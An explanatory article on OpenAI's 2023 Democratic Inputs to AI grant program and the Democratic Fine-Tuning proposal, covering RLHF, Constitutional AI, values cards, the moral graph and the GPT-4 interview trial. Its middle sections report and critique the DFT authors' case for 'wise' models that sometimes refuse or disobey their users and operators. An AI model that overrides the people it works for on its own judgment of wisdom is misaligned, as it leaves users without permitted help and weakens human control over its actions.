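# Democratic Fine-Tuning and OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI Grants

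## What did OpenAI's 2023 grant program ask for?

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. One grant funded a trial of Democratic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a method for letting members of the public shape the values that an AI chatbot acts on. The Institute for Meaning Alignment, a small research group now called the Meaning Alignment Institute, proposed DFT in 2023. The group planned to interview people about their values, combine the answers into a single map, and train a model on that map.

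The program grew out of a problem every chatbot maker has. People ask chatbots about abortion, politicians and religion, and no single answer will satisfy everyone. Someone has to decide whether the model takes a side, sets out several views or declines to answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that developers of a general AI system "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles to govern it", even if the principles stay hidden.

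In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023), OpenAI acknowledged that users had been sharing ChatGPT answers they considered politically biased or offensive. It granted that many of the complaints were valid.

### How a company's choices reach a model

OpenAI explained in the same post that it built ChatGPT in two steps. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. It might learn, for example, to finish the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned". From billions of sentences it learns grammar, facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in the text. This step does little to settle how the model should respond to a question about abortion, since the internet contains conflicting views on the subject.

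In the second step, fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a smaller, carefully prepared dataset to narrow down what it does. The company's decisions take effect at this step. Nobody can write an instruction for each question a user might ask, so OpenAI wrote guidelines, human reviewers used them to rate sample answers, and the model generalized from the ratings to questions that no reviewer had seen. The guidelines ranged from specific rules, such as one against completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", which is itself a policy on controversy that OpenAI chose.

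The usual technique for turning such ratings into behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
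2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for a set of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much the contractors would like it.
3. GPT-3 produced answers to a third set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 toward answers with higher scores.

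Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A fairly small amount of human judgment at this stage changes a model a great deal, so it matters whose judgment is used.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of 40 contractors, whom it hired after a screening test, and of the researchers who instructed them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and did not claim to have captured human values in general. To check whether the model had merely learned its trainers' quirks, they also showed its outputs to contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. The researchers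 left for later work how the model would fare with people other than contractors, or on questions where people disagree about the right behavior. A company might want a public process for such contested questions.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, replaces many of the human ratings with a short written list of principles. In the first of two training stages, the model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticizes its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, and then rewrites the answer. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, but its rewritten answer advised against breaking in. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model, instead of a person, picks the better of two answers by consulting a principle. The model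 replaced human judgments only about harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

This approach is attractive because anyone can read the principles. Bai and colleagues used about ten of them, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. They pointed out that nobody can feasibly summarize the combined effect of so many labels. But they admitted in a footnote that they had picked their principles in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work.

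Anthropic published a longer list in May 2023 for its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) says the company drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, rules from the AI laboratory DeepMind, and its own trial and error, and that the selection "reflects our own choices as designers". Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also told VentureBeat that researchers at the company had collected and chosen the principles. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a detailed document on what Claude is and how it should behave, Fortune (2026) reported. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says of the method in general that designers tend to choose principles specific enough to carry at least some of their own preferences.

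In the spring of 2023, company staff set the standard under both techniques. Contractors applied it under RLHF, while a model did most of this work under Constitutional AI. The public had no formal part in either, and both companies said they wanted to change that. Anthropic wrote that it was exploring more democratic ways to produce a constitution. OpenAI had already announced in February that it planned to improve the model's default behavior, let users customize it within limits, and collect public input on the defaults and limits. It tied the last part to its charter, which promised to avoid an "undue concentration of power", and said that trying to set all the limits alone would break that promise.

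### The call of 25 May 2023

In early May 2023, while OpenAI was preparing the program, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and several colleagues met Colin Megill in San Francisco and asked for his help, according to TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’* (2024). Megill co-founded pol.is, an online tool in which participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, so that organizers can find the statements with broad support. OpenAI opened the program to applicants later that month. Zaremba was the first author listed on the call for applications, and Megill was among the people thanked in it.

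OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. The grants would fund trials of a "democratic process" that people could use to decide how AI systems should behave, within the law. OpenAI reasoned that the law leaves most of a chatbot's conduct open. For example, legislation will not settle when a model should criticize a public figure whom groups view differently, how it should present a disputed view, or whether its default outlook should be that of a median person in the world, in the user's country, in the user's demographic group, or something else. OpenAI wrote that no single person, company or country should dictate such decisions.

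The call then defined its central term, "democratic process," as a process in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, hold deliberative discussions, and decide on an outcome through a transparent procedure. A footnote explained each part of the definition.

OpenAI left the teams to work out who should participate, and a "broadly representative" group did not have to match the national population. A policy question about a minority might call for extra members of that minority, a question about children might call for teachers and psychologists, and a local question might be for the people of one region to decide.

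OpenAI described deliberation in the most detail. It should bring opinions into the open, help participants understand one another, and lead them to reconsider their views. OpenAI said good deliberation ensures that all sides understand the arguments and that any disagreement is about values rather than a superficial misunderstanding. It succeeds if participants end up closer to consensus or with a deeper understanding of where they differ. This test is generous, because a group can finish as divided as it began and still pass. The requirement that people discuss things with each other is harder to meet, and it fits awkwardly with DFT's one-to-one chatbot interviews.

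OpenAI named several possible procedures for making the decision, without favoring any. They included majority voting, elected representatives, liquid democracy (in which people can vote directly or hand their vote to someone they trust), and sortition (in which a randomly selected group decides, as a jury does). OpenAI also pointed applicants to Wikipedia, pol.is, and Community Notes, which lets Twitter users add context to one another's posts. It encouraged applicants to consider how AI could help, for instance by making communication among many people more efficient.

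OpenAI warned that such processes can fail to represent a minority or even a majority, that interest groups can manipulate them, that participants may know too little, and that organizers can engage in "participation washing", which means consulting people mainly for appearances. It called truly democratic design a high bar and asked for best efforts that were "democratic-in-spirit". It also said that it saw the work as a complement to government regulation of AI, not a substitute. Reuters' *OpenAI offers $100,000 grants for ideas on AI governance* noted that the company had been leading calls for regulation but had recently threatened to leave the European Union over its proposed rules.

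#### The questions on offer

Teams had to show their process at work on at least one policy question. They could write their own or take one from OpenAI's list of eight, which included these:

- How far should an assistant adapt itself to a user's tastes and preferences?
- When, if ever, should it give medical, financial or legal advice, or offer emotional support?
- When someone asks an image generator for "a CEO" or "a nurse", how varied should the people in the pictures be?
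- Should answers about topics such as women's rights change with the user's location or culture?

OpenAI preferred questions that a plain yes or no could not adequately answer. It also limited the program to questions about model behavior, though it agreed that a democratic process might also address matters such as AI's economic impact or the distribution of its benefits. It chose model behavior because a developer can modify a model to follow a policy recommended by a public process, then compare the two versions side by side.

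That reasoning assumed somebody would later modify a model, but the call did not require this. It required a working prototype that engaged at least 500 participants, a public report on the findings by 20 October 2023, and the release of any code or other intellectual property under an open-source license. The lack of a training requirement matters for DFT because training a model was the last step of its design and the step it was named for.

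Time and money were both tight. Applications closed on 24 June and OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 14 July, which left the winners 14 weeks to build a tool, recruit 500 people, run the process and write it up. The $100,000 grant came to $200 per participant, which had to cover recruitment, software and staff. Reuters noted that this would not fund much AI research, since AI engineers' salaries easily exceed $100,000. Given these limits, the projects were likely to produce prototypes and would probably recruit participants online.

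#### How OpenAI would judge applications

OpenAI listed eight factors for reviewing applications and did not say how much weight each would carry:

- evaluation: measures of how well the process works, such as participants' satisfaction or shifts in polarization
- robustness against trolls and fake accounts
- inclusiveness and representativeness, including people with little knowledge of AI
- a real chance for minority opinions to get a hearing and for small groups to influence what matters most to them
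- effective moderation, free of the moderators' own biases
- scalability
- actionability, or how far someone could act on the information the process produces
- legibility, or how easy the process is to understand and trust

Some of these are hard to combine. OpenAI used "scalability" to mean that processes should run online, and it conceded that they might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. It was willing to give up some quality of discussion to reach more people, although deliberation was one of the three parts of its own definition of a democratic process. Actionability is hard to combine with a full account of people's reasons. A short, specific rule is easy to act on but conveys little of why people wanted it, while a detailed account of their reasons may leave a developer unsure what to do. Much of DFT's design is an attempt to avoid that trade-off.

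#### Two limits

OpenAI said the experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", but it hoped they would explore questions relevant to its decisions and produce tools that could inform later decisions more directly. Its primary aim was to develop better processes, and it wrote that a team's advances in how to obtain answers mattered more than the answers themselves.

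A cynical reading of the non-binding clause is that OpenAI bought the appearance of public consent for $1 million and gave up no control. A careful funder would also have included the clause, because it would be reckless to promise to obey the output of ten untested methods, each designed and run in about three months. The terms of the May 2023 call fit both readings, so what OpenAI did with the results is better evidence of which is right.

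The second limit affects how to judge the grantees. A team that asked 500 people about medical advice and got a foolish answer could still have succeeded by OpenAI's standard, if the method was sound and someone could improve it. A sensible answer, likewise, is weak evidence for the method that produced it. OpenAI has since acted on the answers too. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about the Model Spec, its rulebook for how its models should behave, and changed the rulebook in response to some of the disagreements it found.

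### Ten teams out of nearly a thousand

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its summary of the program, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), so roughly one applicant in a hundred won a grant. A joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners. OpenAI said that far more than ten teams were qualified and that the committee sought a range of backgrounds and approaches. The winning teams had members from 12 countries and experience in law, journalism, peace-building, machine learning and social science. A grant is therefore decent evidence that the reviewers found a proposal competent and different from the others, but not that they ranked it among the ten best.

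The projects varied considerably. OpenAI (2023) describes them in the public repository for the teams' code. One built a body of precedents for AI behavior, modeled on case law. Another ran small-group video discussions with an AI facilitator, and a third used mathematical arguments from voting theory to reduce many opinions to a short slate with a guarantee of fair representation. Ubuntu-AI worked on returning value to African artists whose work helps train models, and a team from Rappler, the news site of the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, linked online and offline consultations. The entry for DFT lists Joe Edelman, Oliver Klingefjord and Ivan Vendrov, and describes a plan to draw out participants' values in a chat and assemble them into a "moral graph" for fine-tuning models. It is the only one of the ten descriptions that mentions fine-tuning.

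During the program, OpenAI advised the teams and tried to keep them from working in isolation. In September 2023 it held a Demo Day where they presented unfinished work to one another, to OpenAI staff, and to researchers from universities and other AI laboratories. In the recording, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a speaker for the DFT team sorted the grantees into three groups: those collecting cases, those working on representation and participation, and those working on aggregation, which means turning many people's input into a collective result. He put DFT in the aggregation group and said his team would gladly work with others on who should take part and which cases to discuss.

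The teams also had to document their methods in a common format, which Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the program, had started to develop before the grants. A "process card" describes a method in general: its inputs and outputs, side effects, evaluation criteria, and where it might fit among the decisions an organization already makes. A "run report" records what happened in one pilot. Ovadya compared the cards to model cards, the short technical documents that developers publish about machine-learning models. The teams' documents went into a shared online workspace, where people could compare methods and look for parts of one process that might replace parts of another.

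Ovadya explained at OpenAI's Demo Day that the purpose was to make an AI laboratory more likely to adopt something the teams had built. To do that, a laboratory has to know which of its decisions a public process could feed into and whose agreement it would need. Ovadya said a list of those decision points would be invaluable, and he spoke of it as work still to do. One of the OpenAI staff members who opened the day had raised a similar issue, listing the place of democratic processes in AI development among the questions the company was still grappling with. The teams' final reports were due the following month.

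## Who proposed Democratic Fine-Tuning, and why?

Of the three people OpenAI lists for DFT, Joe Edelman had worked on its central idea the longest. In 2008 he was at Couchsurfing, a website that matches travelers with hosts, where the staff tried to maximize the meaningful time members spent together rather than the number of transactions. He later co-founded Time Well Spent with Tristan Harris and others. The group, which became the Center for Humane Technology, wanted social media companies to adopt a similar goal. The podcast The Jim Rutt Show credits Edelman with coining the name "Time Well Spent", which also described a family of metrics that teams at Facebook, Google and Apple adopted.

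Edelman came to think that companies lacked a good enough idea of what to measure. He explained why in a talk released in January 2023, *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations with Meaning*. Suppose the owner of a chain of bars wants them to be good places for friends to connect. Beer sales are a poor measure, since people absorbed in conversation may drink less. Counting smiles on camera fails too, because a manager can raise the score by hiring a comedian. Edelman argued that goals and feelings are also poor measures, since social pressure can shape them. He settled on what people attend to when they make choices they find meaningful, and he listed those things in short texts called "values cards". For a scientist who values deep work, the card includes questions worth pursuing for years and colleagues to think with patiently.

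He had taught these methods to hundreds of students in a paid course since 2017. He admitted in the talk that for years most of them left with mixed results, and that it took four years to get the methods and the teaching right. The DFT team later described its way of surfacing values as the product of over a decade of research, much of which was reading in philosophy and economics and trial and error with students. That experience is useful for designing an interview, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can conduct one or that the resulting cards are accurate.

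Edelman also mentioned a working prototype that used a language model to ask people about their most meaningful experiences and give them values cards. *A Movement for Meaning*, a page from the same project, describes Ivan Vendrov's similar attempt to have a large language model guess people's sources of meaning. Edelman wrote there that he was excited to use values cards for AI alignment. The interview half of DFT therefore existed in some form before OpenAI announced its grants.

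Oliver Klingefjord, the third member, wrote the team's main texts with Edelman. On 29 August 2023 Edelman told newsletter readers that the group was now "The Institute for Meaning Alignment", and he and Klingefjord published their case for DFT the same day. By the end of December the group was using its present name, the Meaning Alignment Institute.

### What the team took from Taylor, Chang and Sen

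The team took its notion of a value from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor held that people not only weigh how strongly they want things but also judge options as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, integrated or fragmented, and that their values supply the language for these judgments. He called this "strong evaluation". *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) treats it as Taylor's central concept.

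*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) turned the idea into a working definition of values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Its example is someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. Being open is only a practical condition, but allowing for intimacy is a value because it concerns something the person cherishes. The emphasis on attention comes more from Edelman than from Taylor, and Edelman acknowledged that Taylor "doesn't put it exactly this way".

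Taylor's idea can include political positions, since a person can find a policy noble because it upholds equality or obedience to God. The team added a rule that slogans and political positions do not count as values. If a participant offers "white supremacy", the chatbot is supposed to look for a more relatable motive underneath, such as protecting one's community, and ask whether the participant endorses that instead. Any later finding that people agree about values depends partly on this rule, because it removes much of what they disagree about before anyone compares their answers.

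The team took its account of how values fit together from Ruth Chang. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks how anyone can weigh considerations as different as the cost, taste and healthfulness of a meal. She answers that a "more comprehensive value" includes them as parts and determines how much each one counts. For example, a philosophy department can compare a more original job candidate with one who is clearer and better on history because originality, clarity and historical sensitivity are all parts of philosophical talent. Chang thinks many comprehensive values have no name, and in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* she says this of the values that combine moral concerns with self-interest. She also says that what matters is how values relate in given circumstances, and the team likewise asks people to compare values within a context.

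Klingefjord and colleagues applied this to differences between people. Say Alice wants a model to be honest, and Betty's value is about when to put honesty first and when to put tact first. If Alice agrees that Betty's value covers what she cared about, the team calls Betty's value wiser in that context. They also drew on Taylor, who used the term "epistemic gain" for a change of outlook in which a person has learned something.

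This goes beyond what Chang argued. She wanted to explain how a sound judgment about competing considerations is possible, and she claimed only that her view deserved to be taken seriously. She did not argue that members of the public could pick out the more comprehensive value by comparing short texts. Okapal also criticizes her case for the view in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. DFT can withstand that criticism because not every choice has to rest on a comprehensive value. People only have to recognize a better-balanced value often enough for DFT to be useful, and a trial can test whether they do.

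The economist Amartya Sen gave the team its reason for collecting values. His field is social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach decisions that reflect its members' views and interests. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Sen recalls an old difficulty with majority rule. One majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so no option wins. In the early 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result, that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four mild-looking conditions at once. The procedure must work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

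Sen traces part of the trouble to a loss of information. Earlier economists compared how much different people would gain or lose from a policy. In the 1930s many came to believe that such comparisons had no scientific basis, which left them with only each person's ranking of the options, roughly what a ballot contains. Edelman adopted Sen's remedy, which was to collect more information. He gave the example of someone who loves walking in forests and prefers one presidential candidate because the other might let the forests be cut down. That person's vote records the choice of candidate but not the reason for it.

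Sen's work supports the general point better than it supports values cards. The Nobel Prize press release credits him with showing that whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule is possible depends on whether people's welfare can be compared, which is a different kind of information from values cards. Edelman thought Sen's later approach, which looks at what people are able to do and be, was too coarse to guide a social app. The idea that values cards are the right addition is the team's own hypothesis.

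Klingefjord and colleagues gave two reasons for not simply holding a vote on values. First, people's values depend on their circumstances, so averaging them loses information about which value suits which situation. Second, people learn, so a procedure that picks the most popular value may select what most people favor now, even if many of them would prefer a minority's value after reading it.

### The argument of August 2023

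*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023) opens by imagining that Instagram's recommender system could wonder whether it was doing right by its users. It would want to know what people are looking for in life and whether they regret what they watched, but it would have only click histories and strings of numbers. Language models are starting to take over such work, and they have been trained on enough philosophy, self-help and personal writing to consider these questions. Edelman and Klingefjord feared that companies would instead train the models to do whatever their operators (the people or organizations running them) wanted.

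Their argument begins with competing marketers, who were already using the same few chatbots to write copy. The authors predicted that marketers would soon fine-tune models on how well that copy beat the competition. Republicans and Democrats would each train models to rile up their own voters and erode the other side's support. Each model would do what its owner wanted, but the public would get more fabricated stories and more anger.

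This is plausible, because a campaign that holds back while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage. But a wiser model only makes the contest less ruthless if the campaigns use it, and a campaign that wants a ruthless model can go to another supplier or train its own. The remedy therefore requires either a law against ruthless models or, as Edelman and Klingefjord were counting on, a wise model so useful that people choose it anyway.

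The authors next argue that armies, governments and financial firms rely on staff who sometimes refuse orders. They point to soldiers who would not launch nuclear weapons and fund managers who turned down deceitful ways of making money. AI systems that are more knowledgeable, cheaper and perfectly loyal could replace these people. The authors call such systems "artificial sociopaths" and think it would be "game over" if they filled the chains of command.

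The loss would be real, and a model trained to refuse bad orders would not fully make up for it. Officers judge orders separately, so if one wrongly accepts a bad order, another may still stop it, whereas copies of one model are likely to all make the same mistake. People also disobey for bad reasons, such as greed or factional loyalty, and a model's refusals could be wrong too. Still, the officers' separate judgment is a good reason to keep humans in some of these positions, an option the paper did not discuss.

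Edelman and Klingefjord conclude from these dangers that there is "only one way" to reduce the risks, which is to train models to act on human values. This is too strong, because a legislature could restrict what campaigns do with AI, or require human approval for certain orders. A company could also train a model to refuse a short list of harmful requests and otherwise obey, as the large laboratories already did to some extent. The team is more careful in its 2024 paper, where it accepts that there are many ways to resolve conflicts between operators' wishes and human values, and presents its work as a complement to law. It still favors changing the models, mainly because AI is improving much faster than legislation, but that is a reason to change the models and pass laws as well.

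The last step is about consent. The authors argue that millions of people will not let a small team at OpenAI decide what counts as wisdom, and that a model which sometimes refuses its users is "politically doomed" unless those users can see how they contributed, or could contribute, to its values. This is a prediction about public opinion, and the evidence in 2023 was mixed. Many people complained about ChatGPT's refusals but kept using it, although OpenAI's staff had written its guidelines. They might object more to a model with authority over soldiers or bank accounts. Participation is also only one of several ways to gain acceptance. People accept rulings from judges they had no part in choosing, partly because judges follow public laws and the losing side can appeal.

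It may also fail to win acceptance. Klingefjord and colleagues later distinguished "input legitimacy", which depends on whether the right people took part and the organizers counted their input properly, from "output legitimacy", which depends on whether the results are good. A person can have a say and still reject the outcome. Edelman and Klingefjord were less sure about legitimacy than about their other aims, because their method departs from one person, one vote. They wondered whether people would see the method as favoring certain groups.

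#### Who would hold the power?

If the public accepts such a model, whoever runs the process gains a great deal of influence. An obedient model leaves decisions to its many operators, some of whom will use it badly. Entitling the model to disobey moves part of that power to the people who shaped its values, which it can apply in millions of conversations at once.

In DFT, the organizers would choose the questions, write the interviewing chatbot's instructions and decide which statements count as values. They would also decide how far to go beyond what participants directly voted for. The authors hoped to find a level that produced a model "wiser than what most users would expect, or would vote for themselves". If the organizers misjudge what is wise, this discretion lets them override the public while claiming to act on its behalf.

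The authors saw part of the danger and warned that the chatbot could plant false values that serve the people running the system. One reader commented under the post that DFT would only move control from AI leaders to a larger group, with no guarantee that the larger group would be wise. The reader wanted a process run by wise elders, which would give power to even fewer people and raise the question of who picks the elders.

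DFT compares well with a company writing the rules by itself, because the public would supply the values and outsiders could inspect the votes. But inspecting the votes wouldn't let outsiders rewrite the chatbot's instructions or stop a company from ignoring the result. The objection would be much weaker if a body independent of the model's owner ran the process and could make the owner follow the result, but Edelman and Klingefjord did not propose one.

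### Four requirements

The team set itself four requirements: legitimacy, breadth, legibility and user experience. It argued that neither RLHF nor Constitutional AI could meet them in a model meant to push back on its users. Its objection on legitimacy was that a small group set the standard under both methods.

Breadth means covering the wide range of situations in which people use a model, including family disputes, illness and trouble at work. Edelman and Klingefjord thought a constitution was too short and general for this. They compared the task to case law, in which courts have worked out, over millions of decisions, how people in particular roles should treat each other. They wanted a process as easy to join as voting and as thoughtful as a court's.

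A short constitution might do better than Klingefjord and colleagues allow, because a capable model can fill in the details. They concede that one could tell a model to be "wise" or "good" and rely on what it already knows about applying such words. They reply that nobody could then tell which values the model was using, or check that they were the best ones available, so their complaint is largely about legibility.

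Legibility means that any user can find out which values shaped an answer, what they mean in practice and how the public selected them. Klingefjord and colleagues objected that Constitutional AI depends on how a model interprets words like "helpful" and "inclusive", and that in RLHF it is hard to see what value a labeler's choice between two answers expresses. They also criticized Collective Constitutional AI, a variant in which members of the public propose and vote on the principles through pol.is. The resulting principles included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

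To show the alternative, they used the example of a Christian girl who asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. A principle such as "tradition" gives the model little guidance. One participant's criterion was whether the model could help the girl find wiser and more experienced people in her life, and an answer is fairly easy to check against that. A model still has to interpret the criterion, so DFT reduces the problem of vague language but doesn't remove it.

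User experience was the hardest of the four for the team's own proposal. People like a model that shares their outlook and does what they ask, and a wise model would sometimes do neither. Edelman and Klingefjord thought it would have to make up for this by helping in unexpected ways. Software developers would be harder to please because they want a dependable tool, and a model that stopped to ask questions or refused would be a serious nuisance. They also often split a job into small pieces, so the model may see too little of it to judge what is at stake.

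RLHF has an advantage here because it trains a model directly on which answers people prefer. The authors reported that in their simulations a wise model already felt different from a "helpful" and "harmless" one, and often better, but they gave no measurements. Their 2024 paper replaces the four requirements with six, which do not include user experience. That leaves a gap in the August argument, which relied on people choosing a wise model over an obedient one.

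### The planned session and its risks

Participants would fill in a form about their background, then go through three stages. In the first, a chatbot would show them a contentious question that someone had put to ChatGPT and ask what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The conversation would continue until the chatbot had written a value they were satisfied with. In the second, they would see other participants' values and select the ones they thought were wise to consider for that question. In the third, they would judge whether another person's value was more comprehensive than their own, and those judgments would form the links of the moral graph. A final screen would show them where their contribution fitted in. The second and third stages were meant to provide some of the benefits of deliberating in person, such as learning from one another.

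Edelman and Klingefjord published their list of risks before they had any results, so it is a useful standard for judging the trial. They worried that the chatbot would lead people toward values they did not hold. They also worried that it would work less well for some groups, such as Nigerians, than for others, such as Europeans and Americans, and that frustrated participants would then drop out, making the data unrepresentative. Describing a value also takes more introspection than stating a preference, which could favor people practiced at it. A reader's notes on Edelman's earlier work, *Rebuilding Society on Meaning*, list the same drawback and add that such values are harder to verify than preferences.

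Their remaining worry was about disputes in which one side has to lose. DFT assumes that people can usually find a value that balances both sides' concerns, and the authors said it should not be used to settle contests of power. They expected rival groups in such a contest to each rank their own value above the other's, so that the links in the graph would form a circle, like the majorities in Sen's example. The organizers would then discard the affected votes and leave the dispute to some other procedure. But people who honestly disagree about what is wise can produce the same circle, and the authors did not explain how an organizer would tell the two cases apart.

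## How did a chatbot turn an opinion into a values card?

In the trial, each participant picked one of three contentious questions that someone might ask ChatGPT and told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People are not used to describing their values, and Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants usually offered a goal, a rule or a slogan instead. The chatbot had to turn this into a values card, so the team needed a definition of a value that a model could apply and a participant could recognize.

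### What goes on a card

An *attentional policy* is any criterion a person pays attention to when making a choice. It is *constitutive* if the person regards attending to it as part of living well, not merely as instrumental to the choice. A *value* is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

In the restaurant example, being open and allowing for intimacy are both attentional policies, but only the second is constitutive and would go on a card. Other cases are less clear. Someone might want a quiet table because it helps conversation or because they cherish quiet for its own sake. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is "a bit vague" and do not defend it at length. In the trial, the chatbot had to settle such cases by asking.

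The team focused on attention because research on how people search through options treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions, each of which keeps or rejects an option. What a person pays attention to along the way is therefore a clue to their criteria. "What did you pay attention to?" is also a more concrete question, because people have to recall a particular occasion to answer it, whereas "What do you value?" tends to produce a word such as "honesty".

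Honesty is the team's own example of why the detail matters. One of its sample cards, "Epistemic Humility", has a summary about matching one's statements to the evidence and being ready to change one's mind. Four criteria follow:

- doubts about a claim that come from the limits of one's methods
- the humility of admitting where one's understanding ends
- the clarity of keeping facts apart from speculation
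- the sense of purpose in revising a belief after meeting counter-evidence

Someone else who claims to value honesty might look for words the listener can't misread, and a third might notice whether a statement feels true in the body. The team gives each a different card. In a talk on the paper, Klingefjord told his audience to ignore a card's title and description, which a model generates, and look at the criteria.

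Even a detailed card leaves a lot for a model to work out, such as which doubts about a claim are worth mentioning. A commenter on the team's announcement in the LessWrong forum, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, argued that the format mainly determines what people spell out and what they leave to the model's common sense. That seems right, and it favors cards over one-word values because cards let people spell out more.

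### The interview

The chatbot opened by showing the participant the question they had picked and asking what ChatGPT should consider in its response. It made up its later questions as the conversation went along. The team's instructions gave it four lines of questioning:

- Similar choices: what does the participant pay attention to when choosing by this value? The chatbot usually began here.
- The good beneath a rule: if the participant offers a rule or slogan, what good thing is the rule there to enable, and what tells them that it is right?
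- Personal history: if they can't answer, can they recall a time when they lived by this value or a similar one, and what they paid attention to then?
- Role models: if no story comes to mind, whom do they admire for living by the value, and what would that person pay attention to?

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, gives two examples of what the questions about rules might uncover. A participant who wants ChatGPT to send the girl in the abortion question to a local religious leader may think she should have wise mentors to advise her. One who says "Her body, her choice" may be concerned that people have to live with the decisions they make.

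In a footnote to the same report, the institute acknowledged that a rule does not always have an underlying value. In such cases, it wrote, the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". The resulting card may record something the participant cares about, but it doesn't explain the opinion they started with, and nothing on the card shows that this has happened.

Once it had a list of criteria, the chatbot was supposed to check that they were constitutive. A separate prompt then turned the list into a card with a title and a short summary. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and then they judged other people's values. The interview was short, since the whole session took a median of 15 minutes.

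Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". That rate is striking because Edelman's paying students had struggled with the same ideas for years. But we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 was good at finding people's values or just at producing a card from whatever they typed, since either would lead to a high completion rate.

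### When two people share a card

To combine the cards, the team had to decide when two people held the same value. It kept a pool of accepted cards, which started empty. After each interview, the software drafted a new card. Before showing it to the participant, the software searched the pool for cards with similar attentional policies, ignoring titles and summaries. It did this by comparing the policies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings.

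A language model then judged whether any neighbor expressed the same value. The instructions set four conditions for a match:

- People following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- The author of one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- The two cards were about equally detailed.
- Both authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight that ought to be corrected on both cards.

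If the model found a match, the participant saw the existing card and rated how well it represented what they cared about. Otherwise the new card joined the pool.

This test is stricter than the one the team had planned. According to *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, two values would count as identical if they led to the same choices in the same situation. Two people might both tell a friend an unwelcome truth, one because she is thinking about the evidence and the other because staying silent would feel dishonest. The final test should keep their values separate, although the planned one could have merged them.

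The 500 participants nevertheless ended up with only 85 distinct values, about one for every six people. This may be because people facing the same question care about similar things, or because the model applied the conditions loosely. In the best available check on the merges, 95% of participants felt that their deduplicated card represented them well, and the team expected to reach 99% with further work.

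That is reassuring about gross errors, but it is weaker evidence that the software merged only identical values, because a person can feel well represented by a card that differs from the value they described. For example, a kind, well-written card about helping someone in distress will suit many people. A harder test would be to show participants three unlabeled cards, consisting of their own draft, the card that replaced it and a similar card that the model had classified as different, and ask them which was theirs.

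### The "Religious Adherence" card

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview. They had used a prompt to rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and they chose the interview with the highest-rated message on the abortion question. The participant, a Christian woman, wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. Because the case is extreme, it can't be used to judge how good a typical interview was, but it is still the most detailed public view of how the chatbot handled disagreement.

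The chatbot asked for a personal story, and she answered with the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself". She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. When the chatbot asked what stood out, she mentioned how scared and worried she had been, other people's feelings, and how she had not considered the full outcome of her actions. She added that she looked to the Bible for guidance.

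An opinion poll would have stopped at her first message. In a few exchanges, the chatbot had drawn out an experience that explained her view and gave her something in common with the girl in the question. Then it wrote the card, which it titled "Religious Adherence". The summary called on ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and the criteria were these:

- situations in which the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions
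- feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from keeping to religious principles
- actions that fit the user's religious beliefs
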